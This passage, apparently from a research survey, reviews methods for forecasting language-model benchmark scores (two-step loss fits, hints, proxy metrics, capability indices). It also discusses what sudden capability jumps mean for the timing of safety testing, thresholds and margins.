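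5. They put the predicted loss from step 3 into the curve from step 4. The final forecast was off by 1.3%, which would be about 0.7 percentage points for a model that scores 50%.

The small models did not show where the top of the S-shaped curve lay, so the team added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy.

MMLU was one of the best cases. These are the errors for the same large model on several tests, as percentages of the true value:

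| Test | Task loss | Accuracy, given the true loss | Accuracy, full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

On ARC-Challenge the two errors added up, since the first step predicted too high a loss and the second step predicted too low an accuracy. On BoolQ and Winogrande the errors partly cancelled, so a good final forecast doesn't prove that both steps worked.

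An error in the predicted loss changes the accuracy forecast most where the curve relating loss to accuracy is steep. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test is 25% plus 75%/(1 + e^{8(L − 0.6)}), where L is the task loss. At a loss of 0.6, accuracy is 62.5%, and overestimating the loss by 7% lowers the forecast by 6 points. At a loss of 1.2, the model is close to guessing, and the same relative error lowers the forecast by only 0.3 points.

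The error averaged 3.8 percentage points over eight tests for this model and 4.2 for one with 13 billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts would fail. Across ten tests, the second step's error had a correlation of 0.82 with the fluctuation in task loss over the last ten checkpoints of a small model. But without Winogrande, one of the ten tests, the correlation in the published figures falls to about 0.33.

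Krajewski and colleagues argue that predicting a score directly from compute is better than predicting it in two steps, which compounds errors. In their comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average and the two-step versions by 4.4 and 4.7. Those averages match the paper's separate results for just five multiple-choice tests, so the comparison seems to exclude GSM8K and coding. Bhagia and colleagues found that predicting accuracy in one step was worse, with an average error of more than 30 points.

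The two teams used different formulas, and Bhagia's extrapolated much further. Bhagia's two large models had about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest small model, whereas Krajewski's had at most 6.7 times the compute of the models in the fit. The direct formula is therefore well supported for short extrapolations from scores already above chance, but Krajewski's results don't show that it works over longer ones.

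### Learning from other model families

A developer with only a few small models can also use results from other developers' models. Ruan and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 and called it "observational scaling laws". According to *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025), it applies principal component analysis to published test scores for many public models to find a few underlying ability factors. A few factors can summarise many scores because models that do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. The method then relates these factors to training compute and to the target score.

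Forecasters can use performance on other tests as an early signal. If a new family's small models improve steadily on tests they can already do, and models from other families at that level have begun to solve a harder task, the forecaster can estimate when the new family will solve it too. This works only if the new family's general abilities translate into the target skill in roughly the same way as the others' do. Ge and colleagues also point out that the method needs a wide range of tests, which can be expensive to run.

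Their own method needs less testing. It calculates each model's loss on 550 example texts and learns how much weight to give each token, so that the weighted loss tracks a particular ability. An S-shaped curve then converts the weighted loss into a score. They fitted this to the smaller models in several public series and predicted the scores of the larger ones. The mean squared error was on the order of 0.001, so the predictions were typically off by a few percentage points.

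Training compute alone predicts scores less well across model families. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula in training compute and prompt length to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The formula predicted the 70-billion-parameter version's scores on arithmetic, common sense and translation to within about 3 points. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it underestimated the common-sense score by 26 points. This difference in accuracy is consistent with Ge's finding that two series of models trained with equal compute on different data mixes scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH.

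### Making the task easier for small models

When small models score near zero on a task, researchers can give them extra help, such as further training on the task, until their scores rise, and then estimate how models would perform without it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues finetuned small models on varying amounts of task data, fitted a law to the effect, and used it to predict the scale at which models without finetuning would begin to improve. The method relies on how quickly small models learn from finetuning, and it predicted improvement in models trained with at most about four times as much compute.

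Van Adrichem and colleagues gave hints instead. They used three methods, each with an adjustable hint level H:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
- Logit mixing adds H times a stronger model's logits to the small model's own logits at every token. The stronger model can see the solution.

At H = 0, the test is unchanged. On GSM8K, Delphi models with less than 10²² operations scored close to zero without hints. With half the words of the solution visible, every model with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The team then fitted one formula to all models and hint levels:

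$$\text{Accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; B + \frac{A-B}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

F is the floor at which weak models stay, and A and B are the upper and lower ends of the S-shaped curve. The formula assumes that hints and compute can replace each other at a fixed rate. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 10, for example, a hint level of 0.4 raises accuracy as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. Under this assumption, small models with hints reach the part of the curve that larger models will reach without them, and setting H to zero gives the forecast.

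With logit mixing, the formula fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ operations predicted the GSM8K accuracy of the largest Delphi model, which had a thousand times more compute, to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. The average error with hints was 3.3 points across nine choices of how many small models to include. This is the best evidence so far that researchers can forecast a rise in accuracy from models that are all still on the flat part of the curve.

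The result depended on averaging three models with different random seeds for most compute budgets. With only one model per budget, the average error was 10.2 points. Chance differences between runs are therefore a practical problem for forecasting, even with a good early signal.

Truncation and masking don't need a stronger model, but beyond ten times the compute on the Delphi series, one forecast much too high a score and the other much too low. Averaging the two forecasts was more accurate. On released model families, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on AIME, but it scored 12%. The averaged hint forecast was off by 3 points.

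All three methods need worked solutions, or at least a model that can already do the task, so they would be hard to use for an ability that no person or model can yet demonstrate. The team also excluded cases from its main results if every model scored zero or every model scored above zero, which left the cases where hints can help most.

### Using more than the average loss

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the range of a language model's likely test scores later in training. The network uses the model's test scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. These probabilities preserve differences between tokens that an average loss hides.

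The network learned from 144 public training runs of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted scores on 66 tests over the remaining 80% with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. S-shaped curves fitted to each test had an average error of 3.6 points, even though they used the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were reasonable, since the range that should have contained 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

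Using token probabilities nearly halved the error on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a text, compared with a version that used only past scores. It made almost no difference on MMLU. The method needs data from the first fifth of the run it is predicting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but can't predict a model's abilities before training begins.

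Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read worked solutions instead of writing their own. At each token, they recorded measures such as whether the correct token was among the model's five most likely choices. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still follow someone else's solution well, and this ability can improve long before the model's problem-solving score does.

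Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Forecasts from the new measure were off by an average of 2.4 points across ten multiple-choice tests, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the ordinary loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the new measure did best on only five of the ten tests, and all the results come from one training run. They did not test such forecasts on hard reasoning problems, where small models' scores are least informative and an early signal would help most.

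The measures may be more useful for choosing training data than for forecasting scores. One measure, computed on models as small as 4 million parameters, correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model more than 85% of the time. Ranking datasets is easier because an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change their order.

### Why other tasks proved unpredictable

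These results seem to conflict with those of Lourie and colleagues, who re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved along a predictable trend. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

The successful forecasts came from narrower conditions:

| Study | Tests | Compute of the target, relative to the largest run in the fit | Average error (points) |
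|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12, without runs near chance | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 8 multiple-choice tests | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 |
| Patel and colleagues | 10 multiple-choice tests | About 18 times, in the same run | 2.4 |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, logit mixing | GSM8K | 10 to 5,600 times | 3.3 |

The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Bhagia's team left BoolQ and Winogrande out of its eight main tests because they were noisy, while Lourie's team kept every task from the earlier study, including some from BIG-bench.

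Lourie and colleagues also set a strict standard, counting a task as predictable only if its score followed a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put S-shaped rises in the "breakthrough" group because such curves are hard to extrapolate, but a two-step forecast uses an S-shaped curve. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks with a simple trend, and some of the others may be predictable by other methods.

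The format of a test can matter as much as its subject. Bhagia and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's full text, noting that the ability to choose the right letter doesn't emerge until models have several billion parameters. Lourie compared CommonsenseQA scores from two earlier studies. The scores changed direction with scale in the study that offered fewer answer choices and followed a clean trend in the other.

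A narrow range of models can hide a trend that a wider range would show. In one of the two studies, BoolQ showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range. The further a trend is extrapolated, the more likely it is to break between the small models and the target.

Most of the successful forecasts also used models trained on a single data mix. To compare models trained on different data, researchers plot the models' scores against their loss on a shared text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can reverse the result. They used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner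 when they measured it on computer code.

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code. Models trained on it can have a low loss on code without being better at conversation, which makes their CoQA scores look poor for their loss. A developer who used this comparison to choose training data could pick either collection, depending on the text used to measure the loss.

Less ambitious predictions about mixed families can still hold up. For example, the upper limits that Zhang and colleagues estimated from compute mostly held for later models. But they checked only later models within the range of compute they had already covered, so they did not test extrapolation to larger ones.

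In most of these studies, the target models had already finished training when the researchers tested their methods, so the researchers could see which formulas, cutoffs and hints worked, even if they kept the targets' scores out of the fit. Marin's loss forecast passed a harder test, because the project registered it in advance.

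## What the debate means for forecasts and safety decisions

Developers planning a new model may want to know whether it will be better on average, whether it will pass a particular test, and whether it will have abilities nobody has thought to test. The research on jumps helps with some of these questions much more than others. A smooth loss curve is good evidence that average capability will keep rising, but it doesn't show when a model will be able to break into a company's network.

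### What each explanation of jumps implies

Average capability is the easiest thing to forecast, because every explanation of jumps is compatible with a smooth average. If a jump comes from strict scoring, the model was improving steadily. If models learn skills abruptly, thousands of small jumps at different times add up to a smooth curve. Chance differences between runs mostly cancel out on broad tests. The average is likely to move suddenly only when something affects many tasks at once, such as a new training stage.

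For single tasks and unlisted abilities, the explanations have different consequences:

| Source of the jump | When will a model pass a known task? | Which unlisted abilities will appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring of long answers | A partial-credit score may rise first | No help, because someone has to choose the task before scoring it |
| Loss threshold or limited storage | Loss may give warning, but only for a fixed data mix | A new mix can add many facts or skills at once |
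| Chance between runs | Forecasters can give only a probability | One run may lack an ability that the next one has |
| New attention patterns | The score gives little warning | Tasks that use the same heads may improve together |
| Feedback in reinforcement learning | Success can stay rare for a long time, then spread quickly | Training can make a habit reliable that was too rare to notice |

None of these explanations helps much to predict abilities that nobody has listed in advance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody can predict an ability they didn't think to measure. People can miss abilities even in a finished model. For example, chain-of-thought prompting greatly improved the maths scores of models that had already been trained.

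### Why progress over time isn't a scaling curve

Public forecasts usually rely on trends over calendar time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Among models not trained to reason this way, the best score rose by only 6 points a year.

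In a scaling experiment, researchers keep the data and training method fixed and add compute. Successive models on the ECI chart differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and the amount of computation they use to answer a question, so these slopes are not scaling laws. A slope of 14 points a year doesn't show how much ten times more training compute would raise a model's score. The slope could also change if developers ran out of ways to improve any one of these factors.

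On the day OpenAI introduced reasoning models, Epoch's trend line for them stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the loss of larger and larger pre-trained models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to earlier results and testing it on later ones. On three of four measures of capability, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The results can't show which change caused the acceleration, because developers increased reinforcement learning, computation per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

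The three measures on which progress accelerated mainly test programming and maths, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and progress on it didn't speed up. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of tasks that developers train on, although WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

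Even the date of the acceleration is uncertain. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that ECI progress sped up in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started it.

Forecasters can check whether an old relationship still holds by counting how many new models exceed its limits. Zhang and colleagues set their limits so that about 2% of models at each level of compute would exceed them. If many more than 2% of the next group do, training methods have probably changed and the limits need refitting. This happened with hard mathematics. The check can detect a new training recipe only after someone has released models that use it.

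### A smooth index and a steep test

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar environments, work out the goal and reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%, according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% on 24 July, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

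GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 differed fourfold on ARC-AGI-3 but were almost equal on the ECI, a general index. Sol scored 161.1 and Opus 5 scored 161.6, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Neither beat the ECI record of 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 had set in June.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 may have been less abrupt than it appears from the records, since The Decoder also mentions scores of around 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. Even so, the ECI values alone gave no reason to expect such a difference between Sol and Opus 5.

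A steady rise in general capability can itself produce a steep rise on one test. Epoch AI relates the ECI to each benchmark with an S-shaped curve, which is steeper for some tests than for others. Suppose the curve for one test is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ECI}-170)/2}}$$

A model with an ECI of 160 would score 0.7%, and the score would rise to 7.6% at 165, 50% at 170, and 92% at 175. If the index grows at a steady 14 points a year, each 5-point step takes a little over four months, so the score would go from 0.7% to 92% in about a year.

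This steepness also means that even a good forecast of the average can leave the score on a single test very uncertain. For a model that sets a new ECI record on 1 January 2027, Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval of 166.2 to 176.4. On the test above, those two values correspond to scores of 13% and 96%.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems, rose almost as fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports scores of below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5. Fable 5's ECI is 12.5 points higher than Opus 4.5's, whereas the trend implies a gain of about 7.6 points over the six and a half months between their releases. Part of the excess is due to Opus 4.5 being about three points behind the best model of its time.

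OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called the model "a meaningful step change". That is a fair description of its performance on ARC-AGI-3, but a jump on one benchmark doesn't show that Astra's abilities in general departed from their trend.

The ECI is smooth partly because it averages so many tests, much as the pre-training loss averages over tokens. It also has weaknesses: developers can train for particular benchmarks, specialised models can score low despite excelling in their own field, and old values shift when Epoch adds new data. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress using Epoch's data, put the frontier at 174 in November 2026. That would be near the top of Epoch's 90% interval for the month, but Globaia's score for GPT-4 is four points lower than the one in Epoch's September table, so the two sets of values may not be comparable.

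### How much depends on the test setup

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in two results published on the same day. The difference came largely from the harness, the program that presents the test to the model and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

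Both tests used the same model. The higher-scoring one also cost less, $19,000 against $26,000, and used a lower reasoning-effort setting. A safety rule that took effect at 80% would have applied under one harness but not the other.

Harnesses can also reveal abilities early. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system from May 2026 in which six agents with fixed roles shared files and built a working model of each environment. It scored 38.1% on the public demonstration environments, two months before the verified record reached 30%. Its developers reported this score themselves, and the public environments may be easier than the hidden ones, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, forecasters could have taken results like this as a sign that existing models were closer to solving the test than their ordinary scores suggested.

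By November, scores on ARC-AGI-3 had split into two groups. Of the nine models with results from 7 October to 20 November in ARC Prize's *Results*, four scored above 97% and five scored below 6%. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the previous version of the test, less than ten points behind Gemini 4 Argon, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, where Argon scored 97.5%. Different harnesses may account for some of this gap. The results also show that the best models can almost solve a test while many new models still score only a few percent.

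The time horizon, another widely used measure, has similar problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend in time horizons depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

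METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than 15 months of progress at METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months.

### Forecasts that fell short

A recent forecast was too low for models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. In *Think Fast*, researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of such models. Their median forecast was that the time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers estimated that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra may therefore have reached the level forecast for the end of the decade in 2026.

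It is uncertain how far off the forecast was, because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The researchers' full range runs from 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would be well ahead of the forecast for 2028, which was based on seven years of data.

According to CSET, forecasters in contests run by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt greatly underestimated in 2021 how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022, but their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. A few contests and one time-horizon forecast are too little evidence to show that forecasters are always too cautious, but they suggest that forecasters should treat a fast rise as more likely than a curve fitted to past scores would imply.

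### The safety argument from surprise

Developers need time to build safeguards. If they start only after tests show a dangerous ability, and that ability appears between two tests, they will have a dangerous model before the safeguards are ready. CSET gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities.

A model's potential for harm can increase suddenly even without an abrupt change inside the network. For example, a hacking attempt that fails at its last step may do little damage, so gradual improvement at each step can cause a sudden increase in harm. A strict score that counts only complete successes measures what matters in this case, so a jump that appears under such scoring is still dangerous.

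The scoring explanation does offer a chance of earlier warning. Rylan Schaeffer, who led the mirage paper, argued in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that this applies even to artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

CSET objects that researchers designed the smooth scores after they knew where the jumps were. A forecaster needs the right score before a jump happens. Finding that score is hardest for complicated dangerous tasks, such as planning a biological attack. In an experiment by the RAND Corporation, groups of people spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring such plans, with and without help from a language model. No obvious partial score would predict how large a model must be for its help to become significant.

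Preparing and running such trials on GPT-4 took almost a year after its release. Developers now replace their best models within months, so by the time a trial that long ends, few people may still use the model it tested.

Schaeffer's case for early warning has become stronger, because van Adrichem and colleagues found that giving small models hints can reveal a coming rise in maths scores. But the hints require worked solutions, which may not exist for a dangerous task that nobody has yet carried out. Schaeffer's later work also found that some continuous scores are hard to predict. Better metrics are therefore a reasonable way to avoid surprises on well-defined tasks whose steps a program can check, but they work poorly for abilities that nobody has listed.

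### How often to test

Many safety decisions depend on thresholds. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both models reached the "critical" level of risk in cybersecurity and the "high" level in biology and chemistry. Astra was OpenAI's first public model at the "high" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests.

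Levels like these turn a gradual increase in ability into a sudden change in what the developer has to do. They work only if the time between tests plus the time needed to prepare safeguards is shorter than the time a model family takes to get from the warning score to the dangerous one.

On the S-shaped test above, the success rate rises from 5% to 50% over 5.9 ECI points, or about five months at the current trend. If a 50% success rate is dangerous and safeguards take three months to put in place, the developer has to test at least every two months to catch the rise from 5% in time. A warning at 1% would come almost three months earlier than one at 5%. But a model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, so the earlier warning requires many more attempts.

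Some rises would be too fast for this schedule. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart. Sol's best ARC-AGI-3 score in the earlier record was 7.8%, and Astra's best under the Standard harness was 62.7%. A developer who needed three months to prepare, and started only after seeing Sol's score, would not have been ready when Astra was released. It would have needed an earlier warning from a source other than this test, or safeguards that were ready before any warning.

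Scheduling tests by date alone also makes little sense if models change at irregular intervals. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain serious risks, such as models that copy themselves and operate without human control. It then checked GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it a low-risk increment, with no important changes in its design, training incentives or access to tools. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, which makes the report less independent than an unrestricted review.

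METR's conditions are sensible given the evidence on jumps. A new data mix, a new kind of reinforcement learning or a better harness can change what a model can do without making it larger, so each is a reason to test again. A rule that required new tests only after a certain increase in pre-training compute would not cover these changes.

### Margins and partial credit

A threshold also needs a margin for measurement error. If a developer regarded a four-hour time horizon as dangerous, METR's central estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be below the threshold, but the top of its uncertainty range would be almost two hours above it. A cautious developer would act when the top of the range crosses the threshold, although this would sometimes mean imposing safeguards on a model that doesn't need them.

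Partial-credit tests can show how much margin remains. The table describes a 20-step attack in which each step has the same chance of success and any failure ends the attempt.

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Finishes in one attempt | Finishes at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12% | 73% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 36% | 99% |
| 98% | 16.3 | 67% | Over 99.9% |

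An attacker who can try ten times will probably succeed with a model that completes only eight of the 20 steps on average, so the average can understate the danger.

The UK AI Security Institute saw a similar threshold effect in a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview later completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting only finished attacks would have hidden most of the earlier model's progress. The average could also mislead if every attempt stopped at the same difficult step, because the model might then need only one new skill to finish.

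How to count repeated attempts depends on the purpose of the test. On a benchmark of spreadsheet and report analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra gave correct answers on all five attempts for 62.5% of questions, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If attempts at a question are independent, its average accuracy on a single attempt is between 62.5% and 91%. A company that relies on the answers cares about success on all five attempts, but for a dangerous task, the more relevant number is how often the model succeeds at least once.

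Current commercial tests use both kinds of scoring. OpenAI claims a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a partial-credit test of professional work. It also claims more than twice Fable's pass rate on a legal test that gives zero for any material factual error. Because the tasks differ, this doesn't show that strict scoring caused the larger gap. Evaluators could find out by publishing both scores for the same attempts. They should publish both for safety purposes anyway, since the strict score shows whether a model can already do harm and the partial score may show how close it is to being able to.

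### What fragile training adds to the uncertainty

Training failures affect forecasts of dates more than forecasts of average capability. By the scaling formula, wasting a tenth of the compute would raise the loss of a 100-billion-parameter model by only about 0.003. But if a model trains only 55% of the time, as OPT-175B may have, 60 days of planned training take 109 days. At the current trend, ECI rises by almost two points in those seven extra weeks.

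Discarded training also makes compute estimates less reliable. Someone who estimated the K2-Horizon flagship's training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run would double-count the steps repeated after each rollback, although the final model benefited from them only once. A forecaster should use the compute that went into the final model to predict its loss, and all the compute, including failed attempts, to predict its cost and release date.

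The choice of checkpoint also matters for safety tests. A test for dangerous abilities could be falsely reassuring if a developer ran it during a temporary drop in scores, like the one in K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model. Testing neighbouring checkpoints would reduce this risk and cost little compared with another training run.

Chance differences between full runs are much harder to allow for. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of three sizes, and each model has a 20% chance of learning some dangerous skill. The chance that all three lack it is 51%. The developer might then conclude that the skill is out of reach at those sizes, when another model trained with the same settings could have learned it. In a safety case based on one run per size, a missing skill should therefore count as weak evidence that models of that size can't learn it, especially if slightly larger models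 have it.
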